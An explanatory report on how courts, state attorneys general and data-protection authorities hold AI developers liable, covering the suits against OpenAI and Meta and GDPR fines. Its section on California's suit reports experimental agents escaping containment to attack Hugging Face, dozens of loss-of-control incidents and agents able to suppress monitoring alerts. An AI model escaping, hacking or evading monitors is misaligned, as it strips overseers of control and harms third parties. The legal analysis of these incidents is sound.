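In California, the claim is most likely to fail on causation, because the girl was ill before she used the chatbot and the developer will read the helpline messages aloud to the jury. A free speech defense is a smaller risk at trial but a larger one on appeal, where a single ruling could end every similar case.

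German law normally sets a higher standard of proof, because a judge in a civil case must be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the chatbot caused the attempt. A Californian jury would have to side with the girl on that point, but a German judge would have to reject her claim unless she first showed that the system's complexity made full proof excessively difficult. If she did, 60 per cent should be enough for the judge to presume that the chatbot caused the attempt, and the developer would have to disprove it. Much therefore depends on how readily judges accept that a chatbot is too complex for ordinary proof. The developer will argue that it isn't, because the chat logs are in plain German and anyone can read them.

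The hardest part of the German claim would probably be proving that the chatbot was defective. The girl would have to establish what safety a teenager is entitled to expect from a product that also directed her to a helpline. She would have no American-style jury to persuade. Breach of certain mandatory rules would create a presumption of defect, but few such rules apply to chatbots.

Her family might also decide not to sue. The loser in a German case pays both sides' statutory legal costs, and lawyers can work for a share of the winnings only in limited circumstances. German awards for pain and suffering rarely reach a million euros, even for catastrophic injuries. In an invented example where the girl had a 60 per cent chance of winning €100,000 in Germany and a 20 per cent chance of winning $5 million in California, the developer's expected payout would be €60,000 in Germany and $1 million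 in California. A law that is easier for victims to use can therefore still put less pressure on a developer.

A German family could try to sue in San Francisco instead, as the Habibs did from Lebanon and the Tumbler Ridge families did from Canada. The developer would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a German court was the more convenient place to hear it.

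## Lawsuits by state and provincial governments

A state can sue without waiting for a family willing to litigate. Unlike a family, it can also demand documents before it sues, collect a penalty for each violation and ask a judge to change a product for all its users. By December 2026, ten US states and the Canadian province of British Columbia had sued OpenAI, and none of the cases had come to trial.

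### From subpoena to settlement

Most of these cases start with an investigative subpoena. In many states an attorney general can issue one without a judge's approval and without evidence that the company broke the law, as long as the documents it demands are relevant to something the office may investigate. But the attorney general can't punish a company for refusing and has to ask a court to order compliance.

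If the state then sues, its main claim is usually deception or unfairness. A deceptive statement must concern something that matters to consumers, and companies often reply that theirs was puffery, vague praise that nobody takes literally. Calling a chatbot helpful is puffery, but telling customers that staff constantly monitor dangerous experiments is a factual claim that a court can check. The statement can appear in a press release or blog post as well as an advertisement. In 2002 California's supreme court let a suit proceed against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories.

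Under the federal test, which many states follow, an unfair practice must be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. It need not involve a false statement. The test resembles the risk-benefit test for a design defect, except that the state doesn't have to identify an injured person.

A public nuisance claim targets a continuing condition, such as a polluted river. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to end the condition and sometimes pay to repair the damage. When many states have similar claims, they tend to negotiate together. The company can then settle with all of them at once, and small states get terms they could hardly win alone.

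The model for such deals is the tobacco settlement. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. The industry had defeated smokers' lawsuits for decades by arguing that they chose to smoke, but that argument was less useful against a state that was paying their hospital bills. More than 40 states followed. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 settled with the four largest companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and other advertising that appealed to children.

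The states achieved this with very little help from judges. Courts had barely tested the nuisance theory, and a federal judge in Texas had dismissed that state's nuisance claim in 1997. The settlement bound only the companies that signed it. Smaller manufacturers that hadn't signed could undercut them, so nearly every state legislature passed a statute that made those manufacturers pay into escrow accounts.

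### New Mexico's $942 million

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state's outside lawyers came from Motley Rice, a firm whose founders had represented states against the tobacco companies. The court split the case so that a jury would decide the consumer-protection claims and a judge would decide the nuisance claim.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation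 case* (2026) gives the number of users as 37,500, a quarter of the state's teenagers. The jury therefore seems to have counted each of them twice, probably once for each kind of unlawful practice.

One juror thought each child was worth the maximum amount, according to Newsday (2026). An economist would want the penalty to reflect the harm to an average user and the chance that Meta would escape other suits. The juror's reasoning is humane but has little to do with either. The state had asked for more than five times the penalty imposed. Meta's shares rose 5 per cent in early after-hours trading, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

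Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, in addition to the penalty.

| Part of the total | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty, 75,000 violations at $5,000 | 375 |
| Treatment | 420 |
| Screening and assessment | 90 |
| Awareness and prevention | 33 |
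| Referral and coordination | 15 |
| Running and evaluating the programme | 9 |
| **Total** | **942** |

Of the $942 million total, only $375 million is a punishment. The other $567 million is for young people's mental health care, and Judge Biedscheid calculated it from the cost of treatment rather than from anything Meta gained. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the sum because other platforms shared responsibility. Meta earns about $60 billion a year, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, so the total is less than six days' profit.

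The legal reasoning may matter more to AI developers than the money. Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state's claim concerned design features rather than what users had posted. He also held that a public nuisance in New Mexico needs no connection to land, relying on a 1940 case in which the state's supreme court treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a nuisance because it endangered a whole community. He rejected the defence that other companies and social problems had contributed to the harm.

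But Biedscheid was much more cautious about changing the product. He ordered Meta to keep teenagers' accounts private by default, to stop recommending them to adult strangers and to file a public report on its compliance every six months for five years. He refused to order the strict age checks that the state wanted. COPPA, a federal children's privacy law, restricts collecting data from children under 13, and he concluded that it prevented him from ordering Meta to collect such data even to check their ages. He also expected strict checks to send children to Meta's competitors, over which he had no jurisdiction. He noted that Britain, the EU and Australia had left the question to their parliaments. He adopted Meta's own proposal instead, though he called it "far from ideal or sufficient".

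*State of New Mexico v. Meta*, a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case, recommends that the legislature now make age verification mandatory. As with tobacco, a victory in court has led the state to ask for a statute. Meta said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

### The suits against OpenAI

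In June 2026 a group of states served OpenAI with a joint investigative subpoena, although reports differ on how many took part. On 1 June, about six weeks after opening its criminal inquiry, Florida sued the company and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026).

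The defendants moved the case to federal court, but in mid-September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Federal courts can put similar cases from across the country before one judge for their early stages, but there is no such procedure for cases in the courts of different states.

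Two weeks later Florida asked the circuit court in rural Highlands County for its temporary injunction. Besides independent guardrails for new models and a ban on use by minors, the state wants the court to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, Stan reports. It also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, which would present the judge with the same difficulty over age checks as Biedscheid's. Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI practically invited the order by calling for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company that asks for industry-wide rules hasn't agreed that one county judge should restrain it alone, as OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed out in reply.

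British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. A Canadian province can use legislation to give itself a stronger claim than most American states could. In 2000, British Columbia passed a statute that let it recover the cost of treating smokers, prove its case with population statistics instead of evidence from individual patients, and sue over conduct from decades earlier. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the statute in 2005, and in 2025 a court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement between three tobacco companies and the provinces and smokers. In 2024, the province introduced a bill that would have covered harmful products more generally, including social media, but shelved it when the largest platforms agreed to work with the government on online safety. A similar statute for chatbots would let the province avoid much of the difficulty that individual families face in proving causation.

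The eight suits of 14 October concern both ChatGPT's effect on users and the danger of AI agents that act outside their developer's control. Arizona, for example, alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. In its claims about agents, Idaho blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune. A deception claim can cover both dangers because OpenAI made reassuring statements about both.

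Apart from the September decision on where Florida's case belongs, no judge appears to have ruled on any of these suits by early December.

### Risky development as a nuisance

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His claims concern what happens inside the company before a model has any users, whereas most of the other states' claims concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. His main example is from July, when experimental agents that had escaped from their test environment broke into Hugging Face.

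California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing its models, despite having assured the public that it strictly controlled these experiments. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed weeks of signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. By his account, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

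California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so Bonta can use it to challenge both OpenAI's statements and its testing. To challenge the statements, he can point to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. The framework calls for continuous, robust monitoring, which Bonta alleges the company never put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not predict this standard, because it wrote the standard itself. But holding developers to their own frameworks means that one with a modest framework faces less legal risk than one with an ambitious framework, even if both run the same tests.

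In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that developing powerful models without adequate containment endangers everybody who relies on a networked computer, and that this danger is itself a nuisance, whether or not a particular escape hurts anyone. The claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. The argument has precedent. In 1844 a New York court held that a man who carelessly kept a large quantity of gunpowder in a wooden building near other houses had created a public nuisance. The New Mexico case about unskilled medicine rested on a similar idea, since the court considered the likely consequences of letting the man continue.

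Other courts have resisted extending nuisance law to modern industries. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that public nuisance did not cover the making, marketing and selling of lawful products. It reasoned in part that a manufacturer has no control over a product after selling it. That reasoning would help OpenAI in a case about a user's misuse of ChatGPT, but it hardly applies to California's claim, which concerns an experimental model that the company had not released and was supposed to be containing.

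Bonta still has to show that the interference with the public was substantial and unreasonable, and OpenAI can argue that most of the incidents did no damage. It can also argue that the nuisance is over, because it said after the attack that it was isolating its test environments, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta answers that nobody outside the company can tell whether the nuisance is over, because OpenAI has not been open about what happened. He served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and says that it sent back blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Suing seven weeks later lets him use discovery, which is broader than the subpoena and which a judge can enforce.

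He wants the court to end the practices, abate the nuisance, impose civil penalties, and make OpenAI return money it obtained improperly and give up its profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a weak defence to liability, and Biedscheid rejected a similar one from Meta. But it is a serious argument about the remedy. Biedscheid refused to impose strict age checks on Meta partly because its competitors wouldn't have to follow them, and a judge in San Francisco might hesitate for the same reason to slow down only one AI developer. Florida's motion unintentionally supports OpenAI's argument by citing a report that OpenAI and Anthropic both face large numbers of incidents in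 which models bypassed guardrails or escaped their test environments.

### What counts as one violation

California can collect up to $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. Bonta named two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, so one violation by both could cost $5,000. As in Florida, the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year in late November, according to The Wall Street Journal.

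| If one violation is | Number | Maximum penalty | OpenAI earns this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Hugging Face customer dataset that the agents accessed | 5 | $25,000 | 16 seconds |
| A loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| A misleading statement | 200 (assumed) | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| A single hostile action by an agent in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million | 15 hours |
| A Californian user whom OpenAI misled | 8 million (assumed) | $40 billion | 10 months |

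The number of datasets comes from Xinhua, and the number of hostile actions comes from Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The 8 million users are about a fifth of California's population. The highest figure for the same conduct under the same statute is 1.6 million times the lowest.

California's courts have not settled on one way to count violations. In 1973 the state's supreme court held that an encyclopedia seller had committed one violation for each customer it misled, however many lies it told that customer. In a case about pelvic implants, a San Diego judge instead counted the misleading communications that Johnson & Johnson sent, such as brochures and instructions. The judge found about 275,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced this to $302 million in 2022. So judges can lower the amount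 per violation when the number of violations is very large, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably prevent a penalty close to $40 billion.

The unit the court counts also changes what a developer gains by being careful. If the court counts incidents, one more escape costs OpenAI $5,000, surely less than the cost of preventing it. If it counts misled users, one more escape adds nothing to the penalty, because the company has already misled them, and the cheapest precaution is to stop making promises. Counting hostile actions works better than either. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so each hour would have cost around $1.5 million, which would give a developer good reason to pay for monitoring that catches an escape quickly. Nothing suggests that the legislature or the courts chose the units with these effects in mind.

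The penalty could be anywhere from trivial to ruinous, so OpenAI can't learn much from it about how much to spend on containment. An order about how the company may operate would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalty would.

### Orders about models that do not exist yet

A judge can punish someone for disobeying an injunction, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. In 1974 New Mexico's supreme court upheld an order against the city of Hobbs, whose sewage plant had contaminated the groundwater. The city had to lay new water lines, connect residents without charge, improve the quality of its effluent and finish by a deadline, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

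Some of what the states want from OpenAI could take the same form. A court could order the company to keep experimental models off the live internet, have staff monitor every dangerous test as it runs, and report every escape within a day. OpenAI has already promised versions of the first two, so it would have difficulty arguing that they are impossible.

A court would find it harder to enforce the request that OpenAI not develop self-improving models, which help to build their successors, until it can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, and the states would also have to settle whose values count. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because the order contained no specific instructions that a court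 could enforce. The requirement that models be "aligned with human values" is much vaguer than the one in that order.

The request also reverses the burden of proof. Normally the state has to prove that a practice is dangerous, but here the developer would have to prove that its model is safe. If nobody knows how to do that, the order amounts to an indefinite ban. That may be what some of the attorneys general want, and some serious people think such a ban would be wise. But it is a decision about the whole field rather than one company.

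Bonta's evidence suggests the proof is getting harder to provide. He notes that OpenAI has reported agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts, and that in November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Boone.

Somebody would also have to judge whether OpenAI had complied. The company announced in late September that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had improved safeguards and alignment. The pause ended on 1 October, three days after Florida filed its motion, and OpenAI decided for itself that it had done enough. Florida's demand for *independent* guardrails is the most sensible part of its request because it addresses this reliance on OpenAI's own judgment. But a Highlands County judge has no technical staff. The judge could appoint an outside monitor at OpenAI's expense, as courts do in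 other complicated cases, but the monitor would still need a standard to apply. In New Mexico, Meta will report on its own compliance to the judge and the state.

Attorneys general have started to hire people who could do some of this work. Bonta is "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. A permanent technical staff that monitors particular companies would closely resemble a regulatory agency. But Bonta's office would also be the plaintiff, so it would be poorly placed to judge neutrally whether OpenAI has complied.

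Florida's request is harder to grant than California's for geographic reasons. Biedscheid could limit his order to New Mexico accounts, and a Florida judge could likewise limit an order about minors using ChatGPT to Florida accounts. But an order about training would in effect apply worldwide, because OpenAI cannot train a model only for people outside Florida, and OpenAI would argue that Florida has no authority over research in San Francisco. California can regulate that research directly because it happens there.

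### Conditions without a lawsuit

Two attorneys general had obtained terms on OpenAI's governance a year earlier without suing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to develop AI to benefit humanity. American charity law requires such an organisation to keep using its assets for its purpose, and the attorney general enforces this on the public's behalf. When OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could have sued to block the plan. During their review, in September 2025, they also warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

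The attorneys general allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead on 28 October 2025 in exchange for commitments about its governance. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI also has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

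These terms avoid several of the problems with the lawsuits. The states didn't have to wait for harm and then prove it, and they didn't have to define alignment, because the terms specify who decides instead of what a safe model is. The states also had leverage, since OpenAI needed their consent to raise money on the conditions its investors wanted. An attorney general who sues has to wait years to get that much leverage.

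But the method works only on a developer that started as a charity and wants something from the state, which rules out Google, Meta and xAI. The undertakings also depend on the people inside OpenAI who apply them. The committee's most concrete power is to stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an experiment, not a release. When Bonta sued in November 2026, he relied on competition and nuisance law rather than charity law. One of the two defendants was the OpenAI Foundation, which he had counted on to keep the company safe.

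## Case decisions by data protection authorities

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT across the country in March 2023, ten days after a data leak and without going to court. Florida, by contrast, asked a judge to restrict ChatGPT in September 2026 and was still waiting for a decision in December. The Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. The GDPR doesn't mention chatbots, but it covers almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people, and developers train language models on billions of web pages full of such information.

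### How a privacy law becomes a rule for AI

An authority can open a case on a complaint or on its own initiative. If people need protection immediately, it can order the company to stop using their data while it investigates. Before it orders lasting changes or imposes a fine, it sends the company a list of suspected breaches and hears its defence.

Four of the regulation's duties matter most to AI developers. First, they need a legal basis for using personal data. No developer can get consent from everyone who appears on the web, so most rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. Second, developers must tell people what they do with the data, including people who have never used the product. Third, the data must be accurate, which is difficult to ensure when a model sometimes invents facts about real people.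 Fourth, developers must build data protection into the product from the start, which the Garante takes to include keeping young children from using it.

The four duties leave open whether a developer may train a model on a public Facebook post and how it should check a child's age. Authorities mostly answer such questions when they decide a case.

### Twenty-nine days without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it might also have exposed names, email addresses and partial credit-card details. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March its president alone signed an urgent order to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, note that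 the order followed months of "vast media coverage", so ChatGPT's fame may have drawn the Garante's attention as much as the leak did. In the order, the Garante also objected to the lack of a proper privacy notice, of a legal basis for training and of any age check, and to ChatGPT's false statements about people.

OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if the company met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month, according to the Garante's news release *ChatGPT* (2023). The table combines some of the conditions, and OpenAI's responses come from the Garante's later decision on the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

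| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data in training, to users and non-users | New privacy policy and help pages, with links before sign-up |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | Online forms and an email address |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Requests by form or email; research on correction continued |
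| Stop citing the user's contract as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interests |
| Exclude minors on the basis of the age they declare | Refused under-13s; let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they confirmed a parent's consent |
| Introduce real age checks by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to check identity documents or estimate age from a selfie |
| Run an information campaign in terms agreed with the Garante | A newspaper interview, notices in two papers, a web page and a planned video, without prior agreement |

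ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and OpenAI said it was "excited" to welcome its Italian users back, Fortune (2023) reported. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists among the changes a form that let all European users keep their chats out of the training data.

Other changes were limited. According to ThePrint, anyone who objected to training had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that proved OpenAI had processed their data. The age check relied on children to give their real date of birth. OpenAI later told the Garante that it tries to correct false statements about a person and, if it can't, stops that person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. This helps the person who complains but doesn't make the model less likely to generate false statements about other people.

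### A fine that OpenAI never paid

The formal case took another eighteen months. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

The Garante faulted OpenAI for being unable to show that it had chosen a legal basis before it began processing the data. The company's first draft of a privacy impact assessment dated from February 2023, nearly three months after launch. A developer can avoid this breach by writing its assessment earlier and then training the same model. The finding does little to settle the much more important question of whether a developer may train on scraped web pages at all.

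The fine had three parts. OpenAI owed €9 million for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante, and €5.68 million, or 38 per cent of the total, for running the wrong information campaign. The €320,000 works out at €727 for each of the 440 Italians potentially affected by the leak, and the €9 million at €5 for each of ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. The second figure would be lower if it counted everyone whose data may have been used in training, which the Garante thought might be the entire population.

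OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about €948 million. The fine was 1.58 per cent of that turnover, and the ceiling was 4 per cent, about €38 million. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The company could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it appealed.

In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee. It held that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case, so it didn't examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

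### Which country's authority decides

A company that handles data across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. That authority investigates and drafts the decision. Other national authorities can object, and if the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, settles the dispute. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

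The lead-authority system doesn't apply to a company with no establishment in the EU, so every national authority can act against it on its own territory. Even when there is a lead authority, the others keep cases that concern only their own country, can take temporary measures in an emergency, and can take over cases that the lead authority declines.

OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian authority, the Garante, issued its order, but the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary only on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had sent OpenAI its list of suspected breaches. The Garante tried to divide the case by sending the accuracy complaint to Ireland, because that breach was continuing, and keeping the breaches it considered finished.

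The Tribunale di Roma held that the entire file should have gone to Ireland as soon as the Irish subsidiary gained recognition. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European board said that pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion concerned continuing breaches. But the board had written only that the problem arises "mainly" with those, and the judge thought this wording could cover finished breaches too. She added that a court shouldn't have to examine the type of breach before deciding which authority has the power to investigate.

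Her rule is easy to apply, but it may leave no authority with the power to act. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), which PPC Land (2026) attributes to the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. A dozen authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. The paper argues that, under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat every pending fine by opening an office in the EU.

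The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), and expects the Irish authority to take over the case. The 2019 opinion supports this view, since it says that transferred proceedings continue before the new lead authority. Still, an authority's power to punish has little effect on a developer if the authority never uses it, and no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

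The Garante could challenge the ruling only before Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, and had not said whether it would when the ruling was issued. That court has been more lenient about regulators' delays. In July 2026, the Corte di Cassazione (2026) rejected a publisher's argument that a €2,000 privacy fine was void because the Garante had taken 22 months to decide a complaint instead of the required one year.

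### Did the order or the fine change the product?

The urgent order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. OpenAI had made or promised nearly all the changes in the table more than a year before the fine, and the Garante dated the end of the main breaches to the day of its order. The Cross-Border Data Forum concludes that OpenAI adopted the changes "not because of a fine but because a regulator forced the issue".

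An order to stop gives a company more reason to act quickly than a fine does, because the company loses users every day until it complies. A fine for past conduct depends much less on what the company does next, and an appeal can postpone payment for years. The Irish authority has also used the faster method. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently.

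Orders alone would give developers little incentive to comply before launch. If the worst consequence of ignoring the GDPR is four weeks offline in one country, a developer may reasonably launch first and write the privacy notice later. OpenAI told the Garante that it had stepped up its compliance work once ChatGPT became popular, and the Garante treated this as proof of negligence. A credible fine is supposed to deter companies that no authority has investigated yet. The Italian fine may have done this for a while, but its annulment presumably weakened the effect.

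An urgent order can also fail to produce lasting change. In February 2023 the Garante blocked Replika, an app from the American company Luka that offers users a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no age check. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) ended that case with a €5 million fine. By then Luka had introduced an age check, but the Garante found it still deficient in several respects. Luka appealed.

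A national order can pressure a developer only as much as the developer values that country's users, and DeepSeek gave up the Italian market without changing its product. The Garante asked DeepSeek's two Chinese operators for information on 28 January 2025, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante blocked the service two days after its request. The service had gained millions of downloads within days, according to the Garante (2026). The block, which may have left Italians better protected, was still in force in March 2026.

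### Clearview AI and the fines nobody collects

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks and built a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching photos with links to their sources. The company has no establishment in the EU, so there is no lead authority, and national authorities ruled one after another on essentially the same conduct. Italy's authority, the Garante, ruled first and fined the company; its *Press Room* lists the fine under March 2022.

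| Place and type of case | Date | Amount | Collected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy fine | March 2022 | €20 million | None reported | No appeal known |
| UK, privacy fine | May 2022 | £7.5 million | None reported | A tribunal annulled it in 2023; a higher tribunal reversed that in October 2025 and sent the case back |
| Greece, privacy fine | July 2022 | €20 million | None reported | No appeal known |
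| France, privacy fine | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | None reported | No appeal known |
| Netherlands, privacy fine | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued breaches | None reported | Clearview lost its right to appeal because it never objected |
| US, class action under Illinois biometric law | March 2025 | A 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million | A claim on future value, not cash | A federal judge approved the settlement |
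| Austria, criminal complaint | October 2025 | None | None | No charges known |

The EU fines total almost €96 million. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed the criminal complaint, it objected that the authorities had found no way to enforce any of them.

The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million, the maximum available. Clearview is so small that 4 per cent of its turnover is less than €20 million, so the fixed ceiling applies. Choosing the maximum shows that all three authorities thought the conduct very bad, but it is little evidence of how they measure harm. The Dutch authority imposed a higher fine, probably by adding up separate breaches. The British authority first proposed about £17 million, then settled on less than half.

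In the British case, the first tribunal ruled that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. Clearview's customers were by then police and security agencies outside the UK, and the tribunal held that British privacy law did not reach a company serving foreign governments. The higher tribunal disagreed. In the three and a half years after the fine, the two sides argued mainly about whether the regulator could act at all, much as in Rome.

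Authorities also have difficulty collecting the fines, because Clearview has no known assets in Europe that they could seize and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The economic effect is the same as when a developer can't afford to pay damages, although Clearview has money that the authorities can't collect.

American plaintiffs didn't have this problem. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and a US court can enforce the result. Clearview couldn't have paid such a sum for millions of people, so the plaintiffs accepted a share of its future value instead. As a result, people who objected to being in the database will receive more if the business prospers. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, in May 2022, probably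 did more to change what Clearview does, because it permanently bars the company from selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States.

European enforcers have tried two ways to get around this difficulty. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, since it could reach the customer but not the supplier. In a complaint in Austria, noyb asked prosecutors to pursue Clearview's managers personally. Managers who ignore a fine on the company may worry more about a warrant when they travel to Europe.

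### How far fines vary

In 2023 the European Data Protection Board issued guidelines meant to make fines more uniform. An authority first classifies a breach as low, medium or high in seriousness. For high seriousness, the starting point lies between 20 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum. The Garante rated OpenAI's main breaches as high, and the legal maximum, 4 per cent of OpenAI's turnover, was about €38 million, so the starting point could have been anywhere from €7.6 million to €38 million. The Garante chose €9 million, but another authority could have chosen four times as much under the same guidelines.

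Even a single authority can impose very different fines for similar breaches. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on Character Technologies, whose companion app had led to the *Garcia* case in Florida. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026), the breaches included poor information for users, inadequate protection by default and failings in the company's impact assessment. PYMNTS reported that the case also involved age verification. Luka's fine for broadly similar breaches with Replika was 32 times as large.

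Turnover doesn't obviously explain the gap. At the 1.58 per cent rate the Garante applied to OpenAI, Luka's €5 million fine would imply a turnover of about €316 million, far more than such a small company is likely to earn. Character Technologies' fine would imply about €10 million. The Garante may have had good reasons for the difference, such as cooperation or the absence of a legal-basis finding among the articles listed, but the developer of a third companion app could hardly predict its own fine from these two.

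There is also statistical evidence that fines vary by country. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2022), by Jukka Ruohonen and Kalle Hjerppe, uses regressions to relate fines from the regulation's first years to facts about each case and the text of the decisions. It found better statistical evidence for a link with features such as the country than with the particular articles that a company had breached. This doesn't prove that authorities treat identical conduct differently, because some countries attract larger companies and worse cases. The Clearview decisions are useful because the company and its conduct were roughly the same in each.

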